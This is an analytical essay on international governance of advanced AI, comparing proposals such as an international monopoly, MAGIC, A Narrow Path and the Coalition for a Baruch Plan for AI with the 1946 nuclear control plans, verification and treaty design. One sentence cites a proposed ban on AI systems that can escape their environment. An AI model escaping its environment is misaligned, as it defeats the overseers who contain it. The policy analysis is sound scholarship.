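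Another option is to keep the nuclear comparison but change the period. The historian Niall Ferguson sees two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers (Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). He looks for parallels in the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union both had large nuclear programmes. Zaidi and Dafoe were drawn to 1946 because influential people in the only country with the bomb were seriously considering giving up their monopoly, which was no longer the case in the period Ferguson uses.

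## Why do some scholars want an international monopoly on advanced AI reconsidered?

Zaidi and Dafoe examined how international control won and lost its supporters in 1946. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) ask whether those supporters were right. They want governments to reconsider an international monopoly, in which only one international body may develop the most advanced AI. They think a regime modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be easier to achieve, and conclude that it is too early to choose. Much of their case for a monopoly rests on the weaknesses they see in the main alternative, which is to limit national programmes and enforce the limits through inspections.

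These scholars are concerned with "transformative AI", which would quickly and irreversibly change some part of economic or social life, and especially with its military use by states. They expect professional norms and national rules to help with many harms but to fail when breaking them brings large rewards. At Asilomar, California, in 1975, biologists agreed on safety measures for recombinant DNA research and relied on professional disapproval to enforce them. But a government racing a rival for military advantage has little reason to fear scientists' disapproval.

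### Four options for states' military AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues call their first option NPT+. A few powers would keep the technology, deny it to everyone else, agree on norms for its use and compensate the excluded states, for example with access to AI services. This arrangement would need comparatively little inspection, because tracking goods across borders is easier than watching what a state does at home. Cheating also matters less, since the tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first.

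But NPT+ leaves the powers free to race each other. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit warheads because, once each could retaliate after any attack, an extra warhead added little. If every improvement in AI remains worth some risk, reducing the number of racers only delays a disaster.

Under verifiable limits, states, including the powers themselves, would cap their development of AI and check that the others complied. National governments or an international agency would enforce the caps, and the agency might have the power to block large training runs.

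An international monopoly would go further and give the most advanced work to a single body.

The remaining option is hegemony by one state, which could arise through economies of scale, a growing lead or a deliberate attempt to lock in a temporary advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues include it because it may well happen. The United States might have attempted hegemony while it alone had the bomb but held back, and they see no reason to expect similar restraint from whoever leads in AI.

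### The missing precedent for verified limits

Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute, though three treaties look like exceptions. Smaller states have given up weapons, but they could rely on a great power for protection.

Major powers signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. These weapons could harm the side that used them, and nuclear weapons were a better deterrent. British analysts at the time saw a "negligible additional deterrent effect" from biological weapons next to the hydrogen bomb. The signatories did not think they could verify compliance, but they signed without verification provisions because they did not expect a violation to endanger them. The Soviet Union then violated the convention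 flagrantly. This counts against the argument that states accepted the ban because the weapons had little value, since a government is unlikely to run a secret programme for weapons it considers useless. Soviet leaders may not have shared the British view.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in space after the superpowers had largely given up on putting them there. Verification was simple because space is easy to observe. The treaty also restricted deployment but not development. A state can respond to a deployed weapon by deploying its own, but it cannot quickly match years of secret research, which is the danger with AI.

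The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a historian's later judgement that these defences would not have changed the strategic balance, and note that the United States withdrew once such defences began to look workable. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives the treaty more credit because each side gave up a possible advantage in future technology. Finke also reports President George W. Bush's reasons for leaving, which included the threat of missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states and the changes that followed the Soviet collapse. On that account, new enemies contributed as much as better technology to the end of the treaty.

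Emery-Xu and colleagues also write that great powers have never accepted monitoring as invasive as the IAEA's. Their own appendix of arms control treaties makes this hard to believe. It lists inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and an "intrusive verification regime" under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. For START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the appendix lists only national technical means, such as satellites. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* counts hundreds of on-site inspections in that treaty's first few years. Great powers have therefore let inspectors in, but they kept other nuclear weapons under all three treaties, so these examples don't refute the narrower claim about weapons without a substitute.

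The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 comes closer to a counterexample, because the leading naval powers limited the size and guns of their own warships, including ships not yet designed. The article lists the treaty in its appendix but does not discuss it. The treaty did not provide for verification, and Finke notes that several parties violated its terms or spirit before Japan gave notice to end it. It shows that great powers will sometimes limit a principal weapon of their day, but not that they will let others inspect it.

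Few weapons are both decisive and without a substitute. It is hard to name a modern example other than nuclear weapons, and the 1946 talks were the most ambitious attempt to keep those out of national hands. The lack of a precedent therefore adds little to the evidence from the failure of those talks. The plan that failed was for an international monopoly, so the record is at least as discouraging for the option that Emery-Xu and colleagues want reconsidered.

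### Discovery, breakout and collapse

A treaty without precedent might still work if states could catch cheating early enough. Emery-Xu and colleagues list five things that anyone proposing verified limits must analyse:

- how long it would take to discover a violation
- how long the violator would need to obtain the forbidden capability, known as the breakout time
- whether other states could disrupt the programme in that time, including by conventional military means
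- where the major powers would stand if the agreement collapsed
- how to get from the present situation to the agreement

Discovering a violation and responding to it must together take less time than breakout. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled this for a leading and a following country that agree to pause frontier AI. If the follower cheats, it advances through its own research, at speed *a*, and by picking up the leader's ideas, which closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap *G* each month. In the simplest version of the model, it catches up after (1/*δ*) ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months. There are fewer ideas to pick up as the gap closes, so a follower six months behind needs about twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

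That time shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding compute. In Gan's example, it falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors who need ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. The inputs are illustrative assumptions, so the decline matters more than the exact figures.

Emery-Xu and colleagues worry that caps could keep several competitors close together on the edge of a breakthrough, and the model also supports this concern. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Yet Emery-Xu and colleagues expect limits to be easiest to negotiate before any country pulls far ahead, because a leader would have to give up its lead. If they are right,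 the best time to negotiate limits would also be when cheating was hardest to deter.

The possibility that an agreement will collapse also affects its terms, because governments will want to know how many data centres each country would then hold and how vulnerable those centres would be. The consultants of 1946 tried to solve the same problem by spreading atomic plants among countries.

### Why a monopoly might need less monitoring

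Emery-Xu and colleagues rely on the Acheson–Lilienthal Report's rejection of inspection. They stress that the report's reasons were political as well as technical, since rival nations would argue endlessly over which uses were acceptable.

They apply this reasoning to AI. A cap leaves large data centres with states and firms, so somebody has to monitor what those centres compute. If one international body held the resources needed for the most advanced AI, nobody would have to supervise national training runs to tell permitted systems from forbidden ones. The body might control the supply of advanced chips, as the Atomic Development Authority would have controlled uranium, and keep its training methods secret. States could still write code and analyse data, as long as nobody could build the most advanced systems without the body.

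Economies of scale might reduce the policing that an international monopoly on advanced AI would need. Emery-Xu and colleagues think AI may tend towards concentration more than nuclear technology did, because leading systems cost a lot to train but little to run, and may help their owners develop the next ones. If major actors such as the United States and the European Union pooled their resources, even other great powers might lose hope of catching up. A monopoly might then arise without much planning, though a cap on development could prevent it.

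Gan's model gives this argument some support, though it includes only two countries and no international body. In the model, the leader stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. In the example, the leader can do this by devoting less than 1 per cent of its compute to making its systems more capable, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. The model also implies that borrowed ideas account for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress, so secrecy about training methods would slow a rival considerably. A monopoly that kept advancing slowly could therefore guard against a secret project more easily than a complete pause could. If the monopoly halted development for several years, breakout time would shrink as it would under any other pause.

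It is uncertain how large the head start would be. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months in 2026, which is unlikely to discourage a great power from competing. The argument from scale holds only if the lead grows or the leading countries join forces.

### What states would have to accept

Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that an international monopoly could erode national sovereignty and that the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, on which the idea is modeled, failed. Each state would ask whether a rival could cheat. The body might seize power for itself, or a group of states might capture it and exclude the others from its benefits. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect countries of the Global South to be especially reluctant to trust richer countries with such an institution. States would consider it only if they had an acute shared interest in ending competition, or if very few actors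 already controlled AI.

Emery-Xu and colleagues offer one reassurance from 1946. An atomic agency run by scientists would have had no means of delivering a warhead, and an AI body might likewise lack the physical forces needed to dominate the world. The comparison is weak because an AI system can attack computer networks without the aircraft or missiles that a bomb needs, and Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves discuss AI's use in cyber weapons. Finke expects a successful global project to become powerful relative to any single member state, which gives governments a reason not to want one.

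Two safeguards might help. Engineers could try to design training runs that start only when every major power has supplied a digital key, much as some nuclear weapons need two people to activate them. The institution could also place its data centres where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons. The keys would protect a state if the institution were captured, but they would also let any holder stop the research. With the data centres exposed, a state with a secret project could destroy them to remove its strongest competitor.

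### How much monitoring would a monopoly remove?

A monopoly might make some inspections unnecessary, but it cannot work if someone else can build the same systems in secret. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of agreements based on AI chips into three jobs: monitoring chips in known facilities, tracking new chips so that none go missing, and finding undeclared facilities.

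A monopoly mainly reduces the work of monitoring known facilities, and the reduction grows as states hand over more computing power to the international body. Companies run finished AI systems on the same kinds of chips that they use to train new ones, so if the body owned only the largest training centres, inspectors would still have to check that nobody was using other data centres for training. If it owned every large AI data centre, inspectors would no longer have to do this, but every country would depend on the body for AI services. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not say how much computing power states would hand over.

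Following new chips remains necessary. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that a monopoly, like a cap, might have to track them.

A monopoly would also still require a search for hidden facilities, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous system falls. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 chips of the Nvidia H100 class because its cooling equipment is unusual for a building of its size. A centre one-tenth as large is harder to identify because its chillers resemble those on hospitals and hotels, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owners actively hide them. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

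Emery-Xu and colleagues recognise the problem. In their closing section they ask whether inspected limits could last, since a given training run needs less computing power every year, which makes evasion easier. They also raise doubts about the monopoly itself in two footnotes. In one, they say that the compute needed to train a computer vision model halves every six months as algorithms improve. In the other, they concede that if even modest AI could help rogue actors make powerful biological weapons, keeping the lead would not be enough, and some form of global verification would be necessary. The monopoly would then largely lose its main practical advantage.

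A monopoly might make secret projects easier to notice, because if most leading researchers worked for one international body, a government assembling a separate team might attract attention. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors will struggle to find undeclared sites if developers spread training over many small clusters, but expects whistleblowers to remain useful because such a network would need many accomplices.

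Some of the advantage also comes from a simple rule, which does not require a monopoly. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that inspectors can enforce a ban on all computing above a set size more easily than a rule that separates good uses from bad ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would gather most AI chips into declared, monitored facilities without transferring them to an international owner. According to the proposal, this should be easy to verify for large data centres, since intelligence agencies probably already know where they are.

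Finke considers a global AI project as one possible condition for relaxing a limit on training, and assumes that everyone outside the project would stay under the original limit. Such a monopoly would need the full system of verified limits as well as a new institution.

### Later work on verification

The case for a monopoly also weakens if inspectors can check national programmes without learning their secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Verification for International AI Governance* under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms, training spread over many small data centres, and treaties that cover secret military uses. They judge that states could not verify rules for data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme would install special-purpose checking hardware in data centres and add a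 jointly verified centre that could process sensitive information without revealing it. Detailed rules for AI in weapons would remain very hard to verify. Trager also co-wrote the 2024 article, but the 2025 report does not prove that he changed his mind, because it says its authors do not necessarily agree with every claim in it.

Harack (2026) likewise argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make agreements credible without forcing states or firms to reveal their secrets. This answers the objection that inspection is too invasive. Governments would still have to find undeclared facilities and respond in time.

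The 2025 report also contains some support for a monopoly. Harack and colleagues judge that agreements to pool resources can already be verified, because international institutions usually give members enough information to see that their contributions aren't being misused. The European Coal and Steel Community did this with resources that mattered to national security. But such checks cover only what members contribute, so a state could take part openly in a joint project while running another in secret.

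Imperfect detection might still be enough to deter cheating. Emery-Xu and colleagues want monitoring that reliably finds violations early, whereas Gan calculates the lowest chance of detection needed to deter cheating, which is 32 per cent under his assumed payoffs. At that detection rate, a state that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. In Gan's model, voluntary cooperation is possible until month 18.9 of the pause, or month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation is impossible from the start.

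Monitoring that used fewer resources would therefore matter a great deal, whether a monopoly or better tools made that possible. But Gan's model includes only the resources that monitoring uses. It leaves out the danger that inspections expose military secrets, which the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2020) consider a main reason arms control is rare. Emery-Xu and colleagues hope a monopoly would reduce that danger.

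## How would a single multinational AGI project work?

Emery-Xu and colleagues want governments to reconsider an international monopoly but leave most of its design open. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis had published a fuller plan a year earlier, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would forbid everyone else to do so. The investor Ian Hogarth had already proposed a similar "island" in the *Financial Times* in April 2023, where a highly secure facility would be the only legal place to build what he called God-like AI.

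Hausenloy and colleagues think that testing a finished system would be too late, because an advanced AI might improve rapidly during training. They want AGI to be regulated before anyone builds it, as biological weapons are. They think overseers would have to watch training as it happens and be able to stop it, which would require a single facility.

### What MAGIC would do

Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block any training run above a set size. Hausenloy and colleagues expect this to need no new domestic monitoring, since the companies already track the size of runs for business purposes. States would have to verify each other's enforcement. To make the ban last, they would keep a directory of AI chips and refuse to export chips, designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed outside the agreement or broke its rules.

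The consortium's researchers would start with models about as capable as the best available at the time, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, and look for designs that people could understand and prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable models. If not, they would stop and wait for new ideas. One candidate was "cognitive emulation", which imitates human-like reasoning to keep a system's limits predictable. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they have little empirical evidence for such designs, and that these could not compete with conventional models trained on more compute. The research plan therefore depends on the moratorium, because otherwise companies would overtake the consortium.

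Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. Computers would have no connection to the internet. Scientists would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and their work would be compartmentalised. They could go to prison for leaking secrets and would be barred from similar work after leaving. Even researchers from member countries would see results only after a review. For example, a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller model might be harmless inside the consortium but make the largest models elsewhere much stronger.

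Any country could join. The United States and China might champion the project with a first group of supporters, but they would have to promise early that others could take part. Hausenloy and colleagues see a conflict between openness and security. To resolve it, they propose that as many states as possible join the moratorium, while a small, vetted group of scientists from different countries does the most advanced research.

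States without access to the laboratory would still share the benefits. The first would be scientific results from narrow systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Much later, members might use general-purpose systems to automate much of their economies. Sharing a scientific result with one more country costs almost nothing, so everyone could have it. Economic gains are harder to divide, and the paper says only that the division should be equitable.

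### What the plan leaves out

Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible or which laws would enforce it. They suggest only that the United States and a few other countries could impose national moratoriums, which might then become the basis of a treaty. Their plan also does not specify the consortium's voting rules, its budget or how it would punish a member that cheats. It therefore leaves open the questions of punishment and the veto, which divided the UNAEC in 1946 and over which its negotiations broke down.

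A reader who shared the idea on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023 thought it lacked agreement from countries and companies, which mattered more than the particular solution. Later work gives little sign of such agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* calls a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, and favours one led by the United States and its allies. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang report that policymakers have shown less interest in an international consortium than in a single national project. They contrast the consortium with the Manhattan Project for superintelligence proposed by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

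Supporters reply that fear could change this. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, an essay in favour of a shared programme, argues that nobody may recognise the moment when AI becomes militarily decisive until it has passed. States that expect to lose the race would then have a reason to attack early, and a shared programme would remove that reason. States might therefore want a joint project, but a government that believes it is winning has less to fear from the race and would give up more by joining.

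### From a joint project to a ban

Miotti soon developed the idea further with Akash Wasil in *Taking control* (2023), a set of recommendations for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. They kept the exclusive laboratory but also made it a regulator and an emergency service. The consortium itself would now set the compute limit above which nobody else could train a model, as well as a lower "danger threshold". Between the two limits, a company could go ahead if it convinced a regulator certified by the consortium that its system was safe. Work below the danger threshold would continue as before.

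Companies would have to supply positive evidence of safety, as nuclear plant operators do. *Taking control* concedes that AI experts do not yet know how to produce such evidence, so in practice the middle tier might stay closed. The emergency service would detect dangerous developments, raise the alarm and use a "kill switch" to halt training or withdraw a model from use. Regulators would hold regular drills, which might include taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

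The plan was for one leading country to cap its own AI development, build a national kill switch and draft a treaty, which most of the major AI powers would sign within a year of the November 2023 summit. Countries that stayed out would face sanctions and lose access to advanced chips. No such treaty was in place by November 2024. A version of the text dated 30 September 2025 names Miotti as its only author but still gives advice for the 2023 summit, so it is weak evidence of what he thought in 2025.

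*A Narrow Path*, which Miotti wrote with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport for ControlAI in 2024, is better evidence. It begins with national laws and policies to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. These would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems, systems that can escape from their environment, and systems whose behaviour nobody can bound in advance. Developers of larger models would need a licence. The next phase would create international institutions, including a joint research project called GUARD, to stop rivalry between states from undoing these rules. Scientists would wait until the last phase to develop transformative AI under human control.

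The plan therefore still includes a joint project, but only after a ban. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to superintelligence, treats the two ideas as alternatives, citing MAGIC for a single international project and *A Narrow Path* for a global moratorium. ControlAI has since written a brief for lawmakers in any country, proposing the same prohibitions along with a licensing regulator and an AI Safety Board. Miotti and his organisation now put prohibition first. Hausenloy and Dennis did not co-write *A Narrow Path*, so it is not evidence of their views.

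MAGIC always included a ban on everyone else, so the change is smaller than it looks. But the newer plan is easier to start, because a country can pass a ban without waiting for others to found a laboratory. It also shifts much of the work to national regulators, who are supposed to be independent of politicians. That independence is unlikely under China's political system. But China's nuclear regulators work with IAEA inspectors even though they belong to ministries led by the Communist Party, which suggests competence and outside checks may matter more than independence.

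Other writers still want a joint laboratory. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, would allow very high-risk AI only in an international laboratory. It would ban still more dangerous systems everywhere, including there, until adequate safety measures exist. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* (2026) builds explicitly on MAGIC. It proposes a central body that would hold most of the world's frontier compute in a small number of secure facilities and coordinate development there. France, Britain and the European Union could start it as a coalition open to everyone and pressure the leading AI powers to join.

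### How close is MAGIC to the Atomic Development Authority?

*MAGIC*, *Taking control* and the summary of *A Narrow Path* do not mention the 1946 plans. Readers, including Rendall and colleagues, have inferred the likeness between these proposals and the plans. *Superintelligence Strategy* likewise calls an international consortium reminiscent of the Baruch Plan.

Miotti's 2023 *TIME* article, *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, comes close to the comparison. It begins with the first atomic test and the bombing of Hiroshima, then moves straight to the founding of CERN in 1952 and the IAEA in 1957. Miotti likens the moratorium to existing controls on uranium. Those controls rely on inspection, however, and the article does not discuss the 1946 plans, which come closer to the exclusive right he wants.

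| | Atomic Development Authority, as proposed in March 1946 | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive mandate | Every dangerous step towards a bomb, from mining to research on explosives | Training above a compute limit, and research beyond a defined level of capability |
| Ownership | The world's useful uranium and thorium, the dangerous plants and the reactor fuel | Its own laboratory and models; companies keep their data centres |
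| Research role | Studying explosives in order to recognise new dangers | Studying advanced AI in order to find safe designs |
| Siting | Plants spread among countries to keep a strategic balance | One site in a neutral country, possibly Singapore, or fewer than ten linked laboratories |
| Safe activities | The Authority licenses reactors and leases them fuel | Narrow AI needs no licence; in *Taking control*, certified regulators supervise a middle tier |
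| Transition | The United States hands over control and knowledge in stages | Leading countries halt their own development, then negotiate a treaty |

The most important difference is ownership. The Authority would have owned the uranium, but companies in MAGIC's member states would keep large numbers of AI chips for lawful purposes, and someone would have to check what those chips were computing. MAGIC's legal monopoly would therefore depend on inspection, the arrangement that the 1946 consultants thought would fail. The 2026 plan is closer to what the consultants proposed, because its central body would control most of the chips.

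The Authority would have scattered its plants among countries to guard against seizure, whereas Hausenloy and colleagues prefer a single site in a country on good terms with both the United States and China, such as Singapore. Singapore has little reason to seize the laboratory, but if anyone did, no other country would have an equivalent. A network of several laboratories could leave other countries with equivalents, though the paper suggests a network only to give researchers more independence.

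MAGIC's order of transition is closer to Gromyko's proposal, which put disarmament before controls, than to Baruch's. If the transition went through national moratoriums, the leading country would likewise have to stop training before it could be sure that others would. The risk is smaller than in 1946, since a country that halts training keeps its existing models and can resume, but it would lose some of its lead to any rival that kept training.

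### Concentrated power and slow decisions

Miotti and Wasil present the consortium as a way to bring AGI under democratic oversight, since a few private companies now make the decisions. But their consortium would run the only AGI project, set the limit on everyone else's research, certify the regulators and operate the kill switch. Its officials could protect their own position by setting the limit lower than safety required.

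The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests dividing the work among a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, a monitoring agency, a laboratory and a separate body to settle disputes. The 2026 plan would let states intervene against the central body itself, first with off-switches they controlled jointly, and in extreme cases a single state could act alone. These safeguards would weaken if the laboratory's systems became far more capable than anything the member states had, so they would work best early on. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* also argues that leaving AGI with competing states would concentrate power too, because governments under pressure to automate their economies and armies would become less accountable to their citizens.

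Sharing authority slows decisions, and the consortium would have to make some quickly. Drills and a kill switch might prepare it for an emergency, but it would also need to revise the compute limit regularly. The 2026 plan estimates that better algorithms and better use of trained models multiply the capability obtainable from the same hardware by about ten each year. If so, the consortium would have to cut its limit by roughly nine-tenths every year to keep the same level of capability forbidden. Each cut would bring more companies under the ban, and their governments would have reason to resist it.

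The 2026 plan recommends streamlined decision-making at first, on the model of the European Coal and Steel Community, whose central authority could make binding decisions on coal and steel for six neighbouring countries. The United States and China would have to accept such an authority over a technology that each considers vital to its security.

### Theft and a single point of failure

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that secrets can be kept, and point out that the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak without revealing its purpose. This is a poor example, because Soviet spies had penetrated the project even though the public did not know its purpose. An international laboratory would be harder to protect, since staff from rival countries would work there legitimately.

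Theft would also do more damage than it did in the 1940s. A government that stole the design of a bomb still needed years to build the plants that made plutonium. A copied AI model is ready to run on any sufficiently large set of chips, and MAGIC would leave such chips in data centres around the world. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, argues that a moratorium on large training runs would no longer be enough once catastrophically dangerous systems existed. Inspectors would have to monitor how people used models as well as how they trained them, even on small clusters of chips.

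The strict security would separate scientists into compartments, giving them fewer chances to notice each other's mistakes. No outside laboratory would be working at the same level to check their results. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, so they consider a network of laboratories with independent scientific direction. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, wants a merged project to be transparent as well as highly secure, though outsiders can check only what the project lets them see.

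Supporters can reply that competing companies are also likely to make mistakes, and that they would fall behind their rivals if they stopped when they found one. A laboratory without rivals could pause for years. This is the best argument for a single project, but it depends on the moratorium holding. If members suspected that a secret project was catching up, they would press the consortium to hurry, and it would be racing again, with all its work in one place.

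### Can a law separate narrow AI from general AI?

Hausenloy and colleagues say that most AI development would continue, including systems for medical imaging and fraud detection. They set the limit by compute, assuming that more compute generally means a more capable system. In 2023, Miotti and Wasil proposed an initial limit at about the size of ChatGPT, which was already a commercial product. Developers have since trained much larger general-purpose models, so a limit at that level would now stop companies from replacing products they already sell.

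*A Narrow Path* relies more on what a system can do, but this raises new disputes. Its ban on AI that improves other AI covers only "found systems", which developers produce by mathematical optimisation rather than write by hand. In online discussion, the proposal's defenders said that this limit left most software alone and affected a very small share of AI activities. A reader pointed out that optimisation also produces the weights of ChatGPT and almost every other useful AI system. Both can be right, since a rule may affect few kinds of activity and still cover the most valuable systems.

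*Keep The Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, offers a more detailed test, which would forbid only systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, would be acceptable because it is narrow and easy to control. Systems that combine two of the properties would remain legal but need careful management. Regulators would have to measure each property, and a developer could turn a lawful system that has two of them into a forbidden one by adding the third.

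Rules for research face the same difficulty at an earlier stage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* permits and encourages work on particular applications if it does not advance general cognitive abilities. An official would have to judge whether the work meets that condition before anyone had done it, and a training method developed for one application may turn out to be useful for many.

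The consultants of 1946 also expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move, but they could define most of the dangerous work by the materials it involved, such as uranium. Hausenloy and colleagues have no comparable test for AI, and they do not assume that narrow systems are always safe. Even the medical and scientific results of MAGIC's own narrow AI would need a safety check before release.

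## What does the campaign for a Baruch Plan for AI ask for?

The MAGIC papers do not make the comparison with the 1946 Baruch Plan explicit, but the activist Rufo Guerreschi named his organisation the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI. The coalition wants a global body with authority over dangerous AI. Its most distinctive claim is Guerreschi's view that the 1946 plan failed because of how states negotiated it, and that a different way of making treaties could succeed.

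### Origins and members

The coalition grew out of the Trustless Computing Association, a Swiss non-profit that Guerreschi founded in 2014. The association had spent years trying to create an international body to certify trustworthy digital communications. In March 2023 it launched the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative to promote a binding AI treaty, according to *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*. By October, *Towards an Open Transnational Constitutional Convention for AI and Digital Communications* (2023) had compared Sam Altman to Baruch, because Altman had called for a global assembly on AI modelled on the American Constitutional Convention of 1787.

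Forty people signed the Coalition for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Open Call for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative (v.3)* (2024), including Elisabetta Trenta, a former Italian defence minister, and Akash Wasil, who had co-written *Taking control*. In *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI*, Guerreschi explains that he convened the present coalition in July 2024 to bring together NGOs first and states later. The coalition formally launched on 18 December 2024.

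Guerreschi says the campaign now has ten member NGOs and more than 40 advisers. The members include PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, and a working group of the World Federalist Movement. PauseAI's *CBPAI*, a message to its volunteers, confirms that PauseAI is a member and names Tolga Bilge, who co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, as another. The federalists want world institutions with legal authority over problems that states cannot solve alone, according to WFM/IGP's *Transnational Working Group on the Global Governance of AI*.

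The organisation is small. It spends about $7,500 a month, has one full-time director and relies heavily on volunteers.

### The proposed authority

In *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?*, Guerreschi asks whether the world should copy the Atomic Development Authority for AI. He admires the idea of a single body that strictly controls dangerous research, facilities and materials worldwide. His later funding application, *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, divides the AI version into three parts. A safety agency would set and enforce global standards, a Global Public Benefit AI Lab would develop safe systems, and an IT security agency would provide the secure technology the other two need.

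The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs"*, from April 2024, explains how the lab and the regulator would work together. The organisation would write a measurable definition of "safe AGI" and update it regularly. It would ban systems that did not meet the definition, and build and share the most capable ones that did. Because it may be impossible to prove that an AGI is perfectly safe, the definition would include an acceptable level of catastrophic risk. The organisation might keep exclusive control of one or a few of the most powerful systems.

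Sovereign funds and private investors would pay for the lab, and advance purchases by member governments would serve as security. Member states and their citizens would receive dividends. The estimated cost is more than $15 billion in the 2024 texts and several hundred billion in the later application.

The proposal follows the 1946 plans in its global reach and in making one organisation responsible for both advanced research and enforcement, but it differs on ownership. The Atomic Development Authority would have controlled the world's uranium, whereas the Global Public Benefit AI Lab would deliberately depend on other powers for part of its supply chain, so that each side would have a reason to cooperate. The lab's investors would also expect a return, which would make it harder for the organisation to declare its own best product unsafe.

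The coalition has since shifted its emphasis from building safe AGI towards preventing superintelligence. Guerreschi now says a treaty would be worth having only if it reliably prevented superintelligence and grave misuse, and also reduced the concentration of power and wealth. He acknowledges that many people would rather gamble on superintelligence than accept a treaty that led to an authoritarian world. The coalition's 356-page *Strategic Memo* devotes 13 pages to enforcement mechanisms meant to prevent both outcomes.

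### A constitutional convention for AI

In *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?*, Guerreschi blames the failure of 1946 on the veto in the Security Council. He argues that a treaty should still need the great powers' approval, but only at the end of the process, because requiring it from the start lets any one of them prevent a text from emerging.

His model is the making of the United States Constitution. Delegates from five states met at Annapolis in 1786 and called for a convention of all thirteen. That convention met the following year, and its delegations decided by simple majority. Guerreschi set out a version for AI in June 2024, in *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit*, and he and Roberto Savio filled in some of the details in *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention*. Together with the coalition's other papers, they describe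 five steps:

1. A small group of diverse states, perhaps seven, agrees on a mandate for a constituent assembly and on rules for electing it. Early members receive temporary economic and political advantages.
2. The group invites all other states. In the keynote, the United States and China may join only together. The essay with Savio would let them in at any time.
3. The assembly drafts a charter to a deadline, and no state has a veto. Votes depend on population and GDP until poorer countries have caught up in literacy and internet access.
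4. The charter becomes binding when 65 per cent of the participating states have ratified it.
5. States that stayed out can still join, including during compulsory reviews of the charter.

Guerreschi (2025), in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, gave two reasons why the United States and China should not draft the treaty alone. Other states would refuse to obey strict bans they had not helped write, and if the two powers negotiated in private, nobody else could judge their progress until they published a treaty.

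### Where the veto goes

The American precedent supports part of this argument. The Articles of Confederation, the states' earlier agreement, required every state's consent to amendments. The convention of 1787 ignored that rule and let nine states bring the new constitution into force. This change of procedure prevented any single state from vetoing the constitution.

But the nine ratifications bound only the states that had ratified. The union could manage without Rhode Island, which stayed out until 1790, but it needed Virginia and New York far more, and neither had ratified when the ninth state did. If they had refused, the constitution would have been in force without them. An AI charter without the United States and China would be in a worse position, because most of the work it was supposed to control would take place outside it.

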